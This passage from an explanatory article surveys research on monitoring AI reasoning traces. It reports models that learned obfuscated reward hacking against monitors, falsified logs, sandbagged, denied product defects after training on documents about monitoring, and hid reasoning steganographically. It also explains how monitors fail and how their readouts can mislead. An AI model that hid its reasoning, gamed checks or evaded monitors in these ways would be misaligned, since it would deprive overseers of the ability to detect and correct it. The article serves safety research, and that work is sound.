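A developer can also use a monitor to filter solutions without training against it. Baker and colleagues tested this by generating up to 32 solutions to each problem and keeping the first one that the monitor accepted. Early in training, the model trained against the monitor gave more honest solutions than the model trained without that penalty, with the same amount of accepted cheating. From about a quarter of the way through training, cheating increased quickly among the accepted solutions of the model trained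 against the monitor, but stayed low for the other model.

The filter had a different drawback. Midway through training, the ordinary model cheated so often and so openly that it often produced no acceptable solution in 32 attempts. If the monitor rejected 98% of attempts, it would reject all 32 about half the time. This wastes compute and is inconvenient, but the developer at least knows that something is wrong.

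Baker and colleagues use the term "monitorability tax" for what a developer gives up to keep traces useful for oversight. The developer avoids putting strong pressure on the trace, and as a result deploys a slightly weaker model or spends more on each answer. They list several reasons why a developer might not want to do this. Training against the trace can make a model more capable and apparently better behaved, and shorter traces are cheaper. Traces shown to users must also comply with the company's usage policies. Only this last problem can easily be solved another way, by showing users a summary written by a separate model.

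To keep the early gains from training against a monitor, developers would have to stop before the model begins to hack without saying so. This would have been possible in the experiment, because restoring the original tests showed how often the model cheated. Baker and colleagues doubt that developers will have such a measure for more complex tasks.

A developer who can detect hacks could also penalise the hacking itself and leave the trace alone. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tests this on a 7-billion-parameter model that had already picked up a tendency to hack from its fine-tuning examples. A fixed penalty for each detected hack kept the hacking rate below 20% and preserved the model's performance on the real task. Removing the hacks from the examples before reinforcement learning kept hacking near zero. Both methods require knowing which attempts are hacks. Developers without that knowledge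 have more reason to penalise the trace, but it is also harder for them to tell whether doing so has worked.

### Rewarding traces that predict the output

Anwar and colleagues, who work at Qualcomm AI Research and the University of Cambridge, tried giving the trace a reward of its own for being informative. They start from a mathematical account of what a monitor can learn. Let X be the prompt, Z the trace, O the output and Y the property that the monitor looks for, such as whether the output is a hack. The mutual information I(Y; Z | X) measures how much the trace reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows the prompt. If δ is the accuracy that an ideal monitor gains by reading the trace as well as the prompt, then

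0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 · I(Y; Z | X))

For example, if the trace contains 0.005 nats of information about hacking, reading it can improve accuracy by at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points.

In practice a developer may not know which outputs are hacks, so I(Y; Z | X) is hard to reward directly. Anwar and colleagues reward the information that the trace carries about the output as a whole, which splits into two parts:

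I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

The second part is information about the output that has nothing to do with hacking. A trace might show that a program will use a loop, which helps to predict the code, without showing whether the loop solves the problem or prints the expected answers. An informative trace is therefore necessary for monitoring but not sufficient. A real monitor can also do worse than the ideal one, either because it can't work out which output the trace leads to or can't recognise that output as a hack.

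They estimate the information in one attempt by comparing the probability of its output after its own trace with the average probability of that output after all the traces written for the same prompt. Suppose there are four traces (the experiments used 16) and the output has probability 0.8 after its own trace and 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 after the others. The average is 0.25, so the estimate is ln(0.8 / 0.25), or about 1.16 nats. If the model gives the same hacked answer after every trace, the four probabilities are equal and the estimate is zero. The method doesn't require outputs to be labeled as hacks or non-hacks.

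Anwar and colleagues tested this reward on three tasks with deliberate flaws:

- Python problems with two visible tests, which a program could pass by returning the expected answers, while a third test stayed hidden
- difficult maths problems for which the check accepted any negative number as correct
- translating mathematical statements into Lean 4, a language for formal proofs, where the check asked only whether the result compiled, so a trivial statement would pass

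The monitor was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that read the prompt and trace. The table gives results from the end of training, rounded to whole percentages. The last column is calculated from the hacking rate.

| Task and reward | Hacking | Correct solutions | Monitor accuracy | Accuracy of flagging nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, task only | 96% | 3% | 92% | 4% |
| Python, task + monitor | 72% | 25% | 28% | 28% |
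| Python, task + monitor + information | 12% | 71% | 89% | 88% |
| Maths, task only | 99% | 1% | 32% | 1% |
| Maths, task + monitor | 97% | 1% | 6% | 3% |
| Maths, task + monitor + information | 1% | 19% | 94% | 99% |
| Lean, task only | 85% | 14% | 16% | 15% |
| Lean, task + monitor | 98% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Lean, task + monitor + information | 26% | 23% | 51% | 74% |

Adding the monitor to the reward again produced obfuscated reward hacking. On the Python problems, the model hacked less for roughly the first 400 of 1,500 steps, then resumed hacking with traces that the monitor did not flag. This is the pattern expected from the invented example. By the end, the monitor was about as accurate on all three tasks as one that flags nothing.

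On the maths and Lean tasks, the monitor was already failing when the reward did not depend on the trace. The model would work through a maths problem sensibly and then give a negative number. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) likewise reports traces that hid hacks when nothing rewarded concealment. Anwar and colleagues call this obfuscation too, but the model may not have been concealing anything. The maths prompt contained hints about negative answers, and giving one takes no reasoning, so the model had no need to mention it in the trace.

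The traces stayed easy to read under all of these rewards, with average legibility never below 3.9 on a scale from 0 to 4. Coverage, which is meant to measure how fully the trace explains the answer, varied much more, but it could also mislead. On the maths problems, coverage rose from 2.1 to 3.3 when the reward included the monitor, even though the monitor's accuracy fell to 6%. A detailed solution can evidently look like a thorough explanation even if the model then ignores it.

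With the information reward, hacking fell sharply on every task, which is the study's strongest result. The monitor's accuracy is less impressive, because any lenient monitor is accurate when the model seldom hacks. On the Python problems it scored 89%, where flagging nothing would have scored 88%, and on the other two tasks it did worse than flagging nothing would have. These figures can't show that the monitor would catch the remaining hacks. A smaller model trained without the monitor in its reward provides some evidence that it might, since the information reward generally reduced missed hacks there, though it also increased false alarms.

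A model could exploit this reward by copying its answer into the trace. On the Lean task, 53% of traces contained the complete output, compared with none when the model was trained with a reward for correct translations. Much of this copying seems to have been drafting, since the model sometimes revised what it had copied. Deleting the copied passages changed the monitor's accuracy by less than two percentage points on every task. The researchers also told a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, how the reward worked. This model copied its answers more often, but a judge model found deliberate attempts to exploit the reward in only about 1% of traces.

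The information reward lowered performance somewhat. It gave 71% correct solutions on the Python problems, 19% on the maths and 23% on Lean, compared with 78%, 24% and 34% from training on a reward without the flaw. The information reward also needs careful tuning, and when it was too strong, one small model sometimes produced outputs that weren't working hacks. Because the trained model supplies the probabilities, the reward can't discourage text that only this model can interpret. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that a related reward restored useful information to traces in several settings, including one in which models had learned to evade a monitor. Both studies used models that researchers had built to have the problem, so nobody yet knows whether such rewards work on failures that arise by themselves in more capable models.

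### When the monitor stops objecting

When a developer trains a model against a monitor, the monitor's alarms usually fade. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, asked whether this decline reveals anything about the model's behaviour. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Python problems with one visible test and two hidden ones, and repeated each run with three random seeds. The seed changed only the starting values of the trainable parameters and the random choices made while generating text.

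The main monitors cut the trace short, had a copy of the model answer from that point, and checked how often the answer matched the original model's final answer, without judging what the trace said. Early commitment counted as suspicious because a model can return the expected answer immediately if it doesn't solve the problem, whereas a real solution usually takes some working out. One version cut the trace at five points, and the other cut it only at 25% of its length.

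At the end of training, the median suspicion score was exactly zero in all six runs, but the models' results on the hidden tests differed.

| Monitor | Seed | Median suspicion score | Hacks | Passed all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five cuts | 0 | 0 | 15.6% | 42.2% |
| Five cuts | 1 | 0 | 93.8% | 0.8% |
| Five cuts | 2 | 0 | 88.3% | 3.1% |
| One cut | 0 | 0 | 93.0% | 0.8% |
| One cut | 1 | 0 | 13.3% | 30.5% |
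| One cut | 2 | 0 | 9.4% | 34.4% |

The penalty did little to reduce hacking in three of the six runs, compared with a model trained without any monitor, which hacked in 98.4% of attempts. In those three, the traces opened with generic remarks about the task, and the model committed to its hack only after the point where the monitor was applied. Average suspicion scores were no more useful than medians. With the single cut, the run that hacked most had the lowest average suspicion of the three.

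The penalty makes a score of zero easy to reach. It applied only to attempts that committed earlier than others at the same problem, so it always pushed towards later commitment without directly encouraging honest work. Zhou and Tao note this, and they found that the same score accompanied two very different kinds of behaviour, which only the hidden tests could distinguish.

The three better runs might also have switched to near-constant hacking with more training. The others switched at steps 40, 54 and 96 of a 120-step run, so the switch can come late. Zhou and Tao claim only that the three better runs hadn't switched by the end.

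The researchers also trained against a monitor that read the model's activations. All three runs ended with the model hacking in more than 95% of attempts, but the monitor's score was close to zero from the first recorded step, so a developer who looked only at the score would have seen no sign of hacking throughout training. This was caused by an error in the set-up. The researchers had validated the monitor at the end of the model's code, but during training it read a later position, where its score was always near zero.

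Six runs on one task can show that heavy hacking can occur alongside a low score, but not how often it does. The result also doesn't transfer directly to monitors that read the trace for signs of intent. Zhou and Tao tested one such monitor, but it recognised hacks no better than chance in a preliminary test (0.505, where 0.5 is guessing), so they never trained against it. All their runs used a very weak penalty for moving away from the original model. They cite an earlier study by Taufeeque and colleagues, who trained against monitors of internal activations and found that honest behaviour emerged when both that penalty and the penalty for triggering the monitor were strong enough.

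## Accidental and indirect training pressure on reasoning traces

Training can change what a model writes in its reasoning trace even when the developer leaves the trace out of the reward. Rewards on the answer, length limits and examples taken from older models can all affect the trace. Software errors have also let graders see traces that developers meant to hide from them. A developer that never deliberately trains against a monitor may therefore still lose some of the information the monitor needs.

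### Spillover from rewards on the answer

Suppose a developer penalises a model for mentioning cheating in its answers. The penalty doesn't depend on the reasoning trace, but the model may stop mentioning cheating there too, while continuing to cheat. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) calls this feedback spillover, a term from Marks and colleagues, and distinguishes two ways it can happen.

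Conditional spillover happens because the model conditions its answer on the trace. In a hypothetical example, half of a model's traces mention cheating. The answer also mentions it after 60% of those traces, but after only 10% of the others. An answer gets a reward of 0 if it mentions cheating and 1 if it doesn't, so the average reward is 0.4 for traces that mention cheating and 0.9 for the others. Training applies the answer's advantage to the trace too, so traces that mention cheating become rarer even though the reward is based only on the answer.

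A developer could prevent this by applying the penalty only to the answer's tokens. Parametric spillover would remain, because the same parameters generate both the reasoning trace and the answer.

Drori and colleagues reported in 2025 that supervising only a model's output can obfuscate its reasoning trace. Hadida and colleagues found in 2026 that obfuscation learned this way can carry over to new tasks, as *Monitorability Is Trainable* notes, so a penalty on answers about one subject could make traces less informative about another. OpenAI doesn't reward the style or content of traces during reinforcement learning, but Guan and colleagues call the boundary between answer and trace "porous" because pressure on the answer can also affect the trace.

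### Rewards that contradict the prompt

In the example above, the reward punished the model for disclosing something. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, tested a more ordinary mistake, a reward that favours something other than what the prompt asks for. They used three tasks:

- following an instruction within a word limit, with a reward for exceeding the limit
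- scoring two responses that people had liked equally, with a reward for preferring Google's Gemini to Anthropic's Claude
- solving a programming problem, with a reward for passing at least one of ten tests but not all of them

The study trained three open models on each task with rewards that did not match the prompt, along with control versions whose rewards did. A monitor read the prompt, a statement of the task's purpose and the trace, and predicted whether the model was pursuing something other than that purpose. The models with mismatched rewards hacked in 87% of attempts on average, compared with 5% for the controls. The monitor flagged only 18% of the hacks.

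On the first task, a model could reason in its trace about staying within the word limit and then write three times as much. Some traces on the programming task shrank to phrases such as "Output code". A stronger monitor helped somewhat on these two tasks, but not on the scoring task, where the traces rarely mentioned a preference for Gemini.

When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, so that the prompt no longer contradicted the reward, the hacks became even harder to detect in two of the three models. The third model's traces became easier to monitor because they listed the many topics the answer would cover, which suggested a long answer.

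The title overstates one point, since the models hardly hacked before this training and monitorability therefore had no earlier level to fall from. The experiment shows that hacks learned this way can be hard to detect from the start. The hacks were also simple, since a model can write too much or favour Gemini without a plan. A hack that takes several steps might still appear in the trace, as many did in OpenAI's frontier run. The programming reward was also unusual, because a real but incomplete test suite would reward correct programs as well as flawed ones.

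### Shorter traces

A length penalty rewards a model for leaving out anything that doesn't help it reach the answer, including information a monitor needs. Earlier evidence on whether this happens was mixed. MacDermott and colleagues found that penalizing word count had no consistent effect on monitorability, though some of their models learned to exploit the penalty by reasoning in Chinese, presumably because Chinese has no spaces between words. Kaufmann and colleagues found that penalizing length above a threshold reduced monitorability in toy tasks.

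Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, compared three ways of shortening traces. They trained three reasoning models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on about 2,200 competition maths problems. One method cuts off every attempt at a fixed number of tokens, so it puts no pressure on attempts that are already short enough. Another puts a target length in the prompt and penalises the model for going over or under it.

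The last method compares the lengths of correct attempts at the same problem. If three attempts take 400, 600 and 1,200 tokens, their length scores are +0.5, +0.25 and −0.5, which training multiplies by a chosen weight. Attempts of 40, 60 and 120 tokens would get the same scores. The pressure to write less therefore continues however short the traces become, as long as their lengths differ.

To test monitorability, the researchers added something to a prompt that might influence the answer and checked whether a monitor could detect the influence from the trace. In one set of tests, the model was given information about the user's preferences, such as messages that revealed their politics. No trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version on OpenAI's monitorability score, where a perfect monitor gets 1, even though some traces were 70% shorter. The shortest traces still began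 by summarising the user's profile, and they had room to mention that the user's views mattered because this takes only a sentence.

The other tests used medical questions with an added line, such as a claim that most colleagues favoured a particular wrong answer. For most of the trained models, the score fell by 0.1 or less. But with a target of 512 tokens, the lowest tried, it fell by more than 0.2 in all three models. In the smallest, Qwen3-4B, it fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

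This drop depended more on how much training had shortened the traces than on their final length. At the 512-token target, Olmo3-7B wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B did after training with the fixed cut-off, but it scored 0.49, compared with 0.83 for Qwen3-8B. A developer therefore can't set one safe minimum length for every model.

The compressed traces hid the influence in two ways. Qwen3-8B often stopped mentioning it, and the monitor classified 40% of the relevant responses as ignoring the added line, up from 6%. Qwen3-4B more often presented the line as support for a clinical conclusion, as in "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma (C) as the adverse effect", with such cases rising from 11% to 37%. A search for the word "colleagues" would find that sentence, but a reader would have little reason to think that the colleagues' opinion had determined the answer.

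Lewis-Lim and colleagues also measured faithfulness, by testing whether a trace helped other models predict the trained model's answers to similar questions. Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings, mainly because the trained models had become less consistent. For example, the original Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and almost never for anyone else. After training with a 1,000-token target, it predicted diabetes for 91% of those patients, about half of the prediabetic ones and a quarter of those with normal glucose. It still named glucose as the main risk factor in its traces. Adding detail to these traces wouldn't fix the problem, because the model's answers no longer reliably follow from glucose.

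These were small models answering single questions. An agent on a long task has much more to report, and the researchers didn't test whether a length penalty would make it leave out more.

### Older traces and documents about monitoring

Fine-tuning on an older model's traces can pass on gaps as well as odd words. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* points out that OpenAI sometimes trains models on earlier models' outputs, so a later model may inherit traces that are hard to monitor. The later model's own training records might show no pressure on its traces.

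Filtering the examples could make this worse. A developer who removes traces that mention cheating will keep those in which the older model cheated without saying so. A commenter on the review worries that imitation may also teach a model that its traces should look nice, even if the older model had no problem, but is unsure how much this matters. The review gives no measurement of inheritance.

Training on documents can also affect traces. Haskins and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, on invented documents in an experiment that *Monitorability Is Trainable* reproduces. The first set taught the model to conceal product defects from customers. The second described a monitor that read traces and a threat to shut the model down if the monitor found reasoning about concealment.

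None of the documents contained an example of hidden reasoning, and no reward depended on the trace. Yet the model kept denying defects, and its traces revealed less. In the reproduction, it denied 55.6% of real defects, compared with 0.7% before training, and the monitor caught only 39.5% of the denials. Ordinary writing about trace monitoring could conceivably have a similar but weaker effect, but these documents were written to produce it.

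### Measuring the damage

Training pressure can reach traces by so many routes that checking the reward code isn't enough to protect them. In December 2025, OpenAI introduced 13 evaluations, in three groups and covering 24 test environments, to measure monitorability itself.

In intervention tests, which Lewis-Lim and colleagues used, researchers change something in the prompt and check whether a monitor can tell that the change influenced the answer. Process tests use problems that have only a few known solutions. In one, the model must find the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, and experts have listed the physical principles that any correct solution must use. If the model gets the right answer, the monitor should find one of the known solutions in the trace. In outcome-property tests, the monitor predicts something that researchers can check in the output. For example, if the model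 makes the tests pass on an impossible coding task, it must have cheated.

The score, which OpenAI calls g-mean², multiplies the true positive rate by the true negative rate, so a monitor that catches 99% of hacks and correctly clears 99% of other attempts scores 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801. (Process tests use only the true positive rate, because a wrong answer can still come from a valid method.)

Intervention tests must adjust for cases in which the model gives the suggested answer without being influenced by the suggestion. Suppose a prompt hints at one of four options, and the model picks that option 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint accounts for at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, or about 71% of the cases in which the model picks the hinted option. A monitor that flags 71% of those cases gets full credit for detection. One that flags half of them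 gets 0.5 / (60/85), or about 0.71. If that monitor also leaves 95% of the other cases unflagged, with and without the hint, its score is 0.71 × 0.95, or about 0.67.

Guan and colleagues found that longer traces were generally easier to monitor. A monitor that read only the trace did much better than one that read only the actions and answers. Letting the monitor read the answer as well as the trace usually helped, but in a few cases in OpenAI's frontier runs, text in the answer misled it. That text seemed intended to fool a reward model and may have misled the monitor as a side effect.

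OpenAI also trained models of different sizes and compared them at the same level of capability. A smaller model that reasons for longer can often match a larger one that reasons briefly, and it is easier to monitor. However, using the smaller model takes more computation and sometimes means a small loss in capability. OpenAI trained each size only once, so chance may explain some of the differences.

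To see how reinforcement learning affects monitorability, OpenAI tested successive checkpoints from the training of o3 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Average monitorability rose early in both runs and then stayed fairly steady, apart from a dip in the middle of the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max run. This is reassuring about those two runs, but the changes largely tracked the length of the traces, so the results don't separate the effect of the rewards from the effect of writing more.

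On a test for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, the score fell late in training because of a measurement error. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that the model had almost stopped sandbagging by then. The test was counting ordinary mistakes as deliberate ones and penalising the monitor for finding no intent behind them. They now use some of a model's answers to decide whether the intervention had an effect and the rest to calculate the score. With this change, too few usable questions remained after about step 600 to report a result.

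Guan and colleagues tested whether the evaluations could detect real damage by deliberately causing some in models the size of o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model. They rewarded one model for traces that made its later actions hard to predict. Its score fell sharply, mostly because it wrote much less, and some traces eventually consisted of a single filler word such as "Weasel". They penalised another model for discussing three topics, including reward hacking. Only one of the 13 evaluations showed a drop, and it was small. The researchers suspect the penalty had little effect because these topics rarely came up during training. Even so, the result shows that an average over many evaluations can hide a change on one subject.

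### Traces that graders saw by accident

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally let graders read reasoning traces during reinforcement learning for several released models. These graders are language models whose scores help determine the reward. OpenAI discovered the problem when it ran a new automated detection system on past training runs. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts.

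To look for harm, OpenAI compared graders that could see the trace with graders that could not, and found no easily measured effect on the scores. The two kinds of grader agreed about as often as graders without the trace agreed with one another when their prompts differed slightly. OpenAI's monitorability scores also stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and again found no effect, but did not do so for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

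OpenAI concluded that the accident probably had no substantial effect on monitorability. It supported this with experiments in which various amounts of pressure on traces did not change the properties it measured. All but one experiment involved more affected attempts than any released model had.

Redwood Research, which saw an early draft, mostly agreed. Its reviewer estimated that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern about deploying the models that the disclosure would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about rare but important statements. Suppose 0.1% of the affected traces mention a goal of gaining power, and the grader marks down only those. They would make up 1.5% × 0.1% of all attempts, or 15 in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal, with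 no visible change in the average grade or the monitorability score.

OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they thought this unlikely but could not share their reasons. The reviewer estimated a chance of perhaps 3% that the accident had suppressed signs of misaligned goals or other concerning statements. A model that had learned to suppress such statements might still reveal planned harmful actions in its trace. In that case, monitoring for harmful actions would still work, but the developer would have lost early evidence of the model's goals.

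A small share of a frontier run can also be a lot of training. The reviewer supposes a run of ten trillion tokens. If the affected grader scored 1.5% of it, and seeing the trace changed the verdict in 1% of those cases, 1.5 billion tokens would be affected. OpenAI's comparison can't rule out a disagreement as small as 1%. OpenAI doesn't publish the size of its runs, so outsiders can't do this calculation accurately. The reviewer says the evidence would not convince someone who suspected OpenAI of choosing which results to report.

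Anthropic disclosed a larger exposure in its risk update for Claude Mythos, which Redwood Research cites in its collection of these incidents. A technical error exposed about 8% of traces to the reward function. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. In the system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic had already disclosed a different error that exposed far fewer traces, mostly near the end of training. Before that, a miscommunication had exposed traces from Opus 4.

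The 8% for Claude and the 1.5% for GPT-5.4 Thinking are shares of attempts, and neither measures how much the rewards depended on the traces' content. Giving a grader access to traces does no harm if they don't affect its scores. The repeated errors at Anthropic reveal more about its processes, since the first one gave the company a reason to check for others. Redwood Research's reviewer also warns against focusing only on accidental grading, because spillover and inheritance from earlier models could plausibly do more damage than the errors OpenAI found.

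### Better motives or silence

A developer with good measurements of both traces and behaviour may still not know what training has changed. OpenAI's study of metagaming (reasoning about graders and oversight outside the scenario) includes an example from o3. The table compares shares of attempts for a late checkpoint from o3's capability training and the released model, which had since been through safety training.

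| Test | Metagaming before and after | Misaligned actions before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9%, 2.7% | 95.2%, 0.7% |
| Underperforming on a quiz | 23.5%, 54.5% | 1.7%, 10.8% |

The log results could mean that the model now behaves well for good reasons, regardless of the grader. The model could also be behaving well because it expects someone to check, and have learned to leave the grader out of its trace. OpenAI considers both explanations possible and says it is working on ways to distinguish them.

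The near-disappearance of misaligned actions doesn't show which explanation is correct, because we would expect it under either one. The change in the traces is also hard to interpret, because the safety training included SFT on traces that reasoned about OpenAI's rules. o3 may have learned to write about the rules whether or not they were its reason for acting.

The quiz results make one simple version of the second explanation unlikely. If safety training had taught o3 never to mention graders, metagaming would have fallen on the quiz too, but it more than doubled. On an impossible coding task, metagaming barely changed, going from 62.1% to 58.3%. The model could still have learned not to mention graders in scenarios that resembled its safety training.

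A test of a model's motives would need to compare what it does under different beliefs about the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison. It mentions a familiar example of getting the right result for the wrong reason. A game-playing agent learned to run to the right because the coin it was supposed to collect had always been there, a mistake that can be revealed by moving the coin.

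In the log test, a researcher might similarly teach one copy of the model that graders reward honest logs and another that they reward logs with no violations. If the second copy falsified the log more often, the model's behaviour would still depend on what it had learned about graders, even if neither copy mentioned one.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

In April 2026, Guan and colleagues promised that OpenAI would report monitorability results for future frontier reasoning models as long as it relied on trace monitoring for safety. They also added results for older models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking. In September, OpenAI disclosed the substantial decrease in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability, so the company's earlier finding from the o3 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max runs no longer describes its newest models.

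OpenAI says Astra also needs a trace for fewer tasks, so the disclosure does not show that training pressure on the trace was responsible. In December 2025, OpenAI had warned that larger models do more computation per token, which leaves more room for reasoning that never appears in the text. If this is why reasoning is missing from Astra's traces, hiding the traces from graders more carefully would not restore it.

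The two causes could also combine. A length penalty has little effect on a step that the model must write down to get the right answer, because the model would lose the main reward by dropping it. Once the model can do that step internally, the same penalty can remove it from the trace without reducing accuracy. Monitorability might therefore fall in a more capable model even if developers haven't changed how they reward it.

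### Training a model to reveal more

Training can also make a trace reveal more. Yan and Hewitt's method, reward description training, starts with an ordinary training run whose reward may be faulty. A language model looks at attempts from that run and their rewards, then proposes descriptions of what earns a high reward. The researchers keep the description that most helps an untrained model earn a high reward.

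They then restart training from the original model and put this description in the prompt for half of the attempts. They leave it out when they update the model, so the model learns to state the rewarded aim by itself. On the programming task, for example, a trace might say "We need to produce buggy solution". The share of hacks that the monitor caught rose from 18% to 85%.

The models still hacked in 79% of attempts, so the method mostly exposes the problem, and the developer still has to correct the reward. False alarms also increased. Some were failed attempts at a hack, such as a deliberately faulty program that passed no tests and so didn't count as a hack. On the scoring task, the monitor also flagged control models that had learned the right behaviour, because their traces described aiming for a tie regardless of quality, which sounded suspicious but was what the correct reward favoured.

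*Monitorability Is Trainable* tests a different method, which needs no description of the reward. It adapts the information reward from Anwar and colleagues, which rewards a trace for making the model's own output easier to predict. The method applies this reward in a separate stage after other training, without a task reward or a monitor. It gives no extra credit to traces that are already among the most informative, so training focuses on the least informative ones. It also penalises changes in what the model does after a given trace. This penalty would discourage the model from starting to use "marble" to mean "return the expected answer", because its behaviour after that word would have to change.

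In one experiment, the researchers first trained GPT-OSS-120B with a length penalty. On difficult science questions, its average score for coverage and legibility fell from 3.794 to 3.480 out of 4. The new stage recovered 56.3% of this loss and kept 80.2% of the reduction in tokens. On competition maths, it recovered only 23.6% of the loss and kept 72.5% of the reduction.

Another experiment began with a 7-billion-parameter model that researchers had trained to evade a monitor on Python problems.

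| Training | Hacks | Correct solutions | Hacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new stage | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Information reward alone | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Information reward and penalty | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

With both the reward and the penalty, undetected hacks fell from about 85% of attempts to about 17%. Most of this improvement came from the model hacking less. Even if the monitor had still caught only 1.4% of hacks, undetected hacks would have fallen to about 26% of attempts. The researchers call this replacement, because the model switches to different reasoning and behaviour. They distinguish it from revelation, in which the model behaves as before but its trace reveals more.

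The model trained on documents about monitoring also improved in both ways. It denied 24.5% of defects instead of 55.6%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the denials instead of 39.5%. The method helped somewhat even with a model that had no deliberately created problem. One monitor read partial traces on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and predicted whether the response would be unsafe. Its accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe responses, rose from 60.5% to 70.2%.

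Both methods put direct pressure on the trace, which OpenAI tries to avoid. Unlike training against a monitor, neither rewards the model for avoiding detection. Anwar and colleagues argue that the information reward can't make monitoring worse if training only adds information about the output to the trace. But a real run might remove some information while adding more of another kind.

Replacement also makes it harder for a developer to learn what earlier training did. If an accident in training has taught a model to hide a hack, this extra stage may stop the hacking before anyone discovers it. The developer would have a better model but might repeat the accident in the next one, unless it tested the model's behaviour and saved its traces before the extra stage.

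## Steganographic reasoning: the prediction and the evidence

Researchers predicted that a model might write out its reasoning in text that appears to be about something else, which is called steganographic reasoning. Well after that prediction, OpenAI trained a model against a monitor, and the model's plans to cheat disappeared from its traces. Nobody showed that the plans were still there in a hidden form. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) distinguishes steganographic reasoning from two similar behaviours. Suppose a model has to add 17, 28 and 35 while it appears to plan a dinner.

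- In steganographic messaging, the model already has the total, 80, and only has to hide it in the menu.
- In encoded reasoning, the model works out the sum in a format that readers can't follow, and doesn't write a menu at all.
- In steganographic reasoning, the model writes a sensible menu and uses it as scratch paper. It hides the 45 in the first course and then uses it to reach 80.

With steganographic reasoning, a model could think at length in front of a monitor without giving it any reason for suspicion. Encoded reasoning also helps a model work things out, but a reader can see that something is unreadable. The gibberish in Jose's study would be encoded reasoning at most, since it isn't disguised as innocent text. Messaging could let models pass secrets to one another, but it doesn't help a model work anything out.

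Authors use "steganographic reasoning" and "encoded reasoning" differently, so a headline about either can refer to any of several behaviours. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, write "encoded reasoning" for what Schulz and colleagues call steganographic reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, an earlier paper by Schulz, treats steganography as one form of encoded reasoning and excludes the mere reuse of words in a constructed language. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) uses ciphered traces to simulate steganographic reasoning, because current models have only a nascent ability to reason steganographically.

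### The 2023 prediction

Roger and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, started from a conflict in how developers trained models at the time. Training rewarded correct answers, but it also rewarded reasoning that human annotators approved of. Sometimes the answer that earns the most reward depends on a step that an annotator would mark down, such as working out a user's politics in order to flatter them. A model could earn both rewards by taking the step and disguising it. The argument has four premises:

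- The task needs written steps, because the model does worse without them.
- Training penalises the visible steps, for their content or their length.
- The model can compute through disguised text, which means recording a result in innocent wording and using it later.
- Training can find this solution.

The prediction fails if any premise is false. A model can leave out steps it doesn't need and openly write steps that aren't penalized.

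Roger and Greenblatt thought steganographic reasoning might be very hard for a model to learn in training, because human writing contains almost no examples of it. But they pointed out that reinforcement learning can take a system beyond its examples, as when AlphaGo became better at the board game Go than the people whose games it had learned from. They expected steganographic reasoning to become more likely as models improved.

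A model with 80 layers can perform at most about 80 dependent steps per token. If it could disguise its working in every token, a 1,000-token trace could support up to 80,000 dependent steps that a reader would not see.

### A one-step demonstration

Roger and Greenblatt showed that steganographic reasoning could work in a very simple case. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer political questions in line with the user's views, which the prompt gave only indirectly. For example, a user might say they were born in 1950 and liked the president elected when they were 22. To tell whether the user was conservative, the model would have to work out that the election was in 1972 and remember who won.

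A version trained to answer immediately matched the user's views 54% of the time. Another version learned to begin with a bland remark about considering the question, and the wording of the remark encoded the election year. This version matched the user's views 80% of the time. A control version that opened with similar remarks chosen at random did no better than the first, so the improvement came from the encoded year, not the extra tokens.

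This supports the premise that a model can compute through disguised text, but only for a single value with 18 possibilities. The model failed to use the hidden year accurately in two of the six training runs. The researchers also supplied the disguise and 2,000 examples of it, so the experiment can't show that a model would develop one during training without help. Schulz and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, no work before theirs had demonstrated steganographic reasoning in their sense. Roger and Greenblatt's model arguably qualifies, since it stored a result and then used it, but storing one result is much simpler than hiding a chain of reasoning.

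### Rewriting the text as a defence

If a model hides information in its choice of words, changing the words should remove it. Roger and Greenblatt proposed having a second model paraphrase each part of a trace before the first model continues from it. The second model should be weaker than the first, because a model that could read the hidden content might preserve it.

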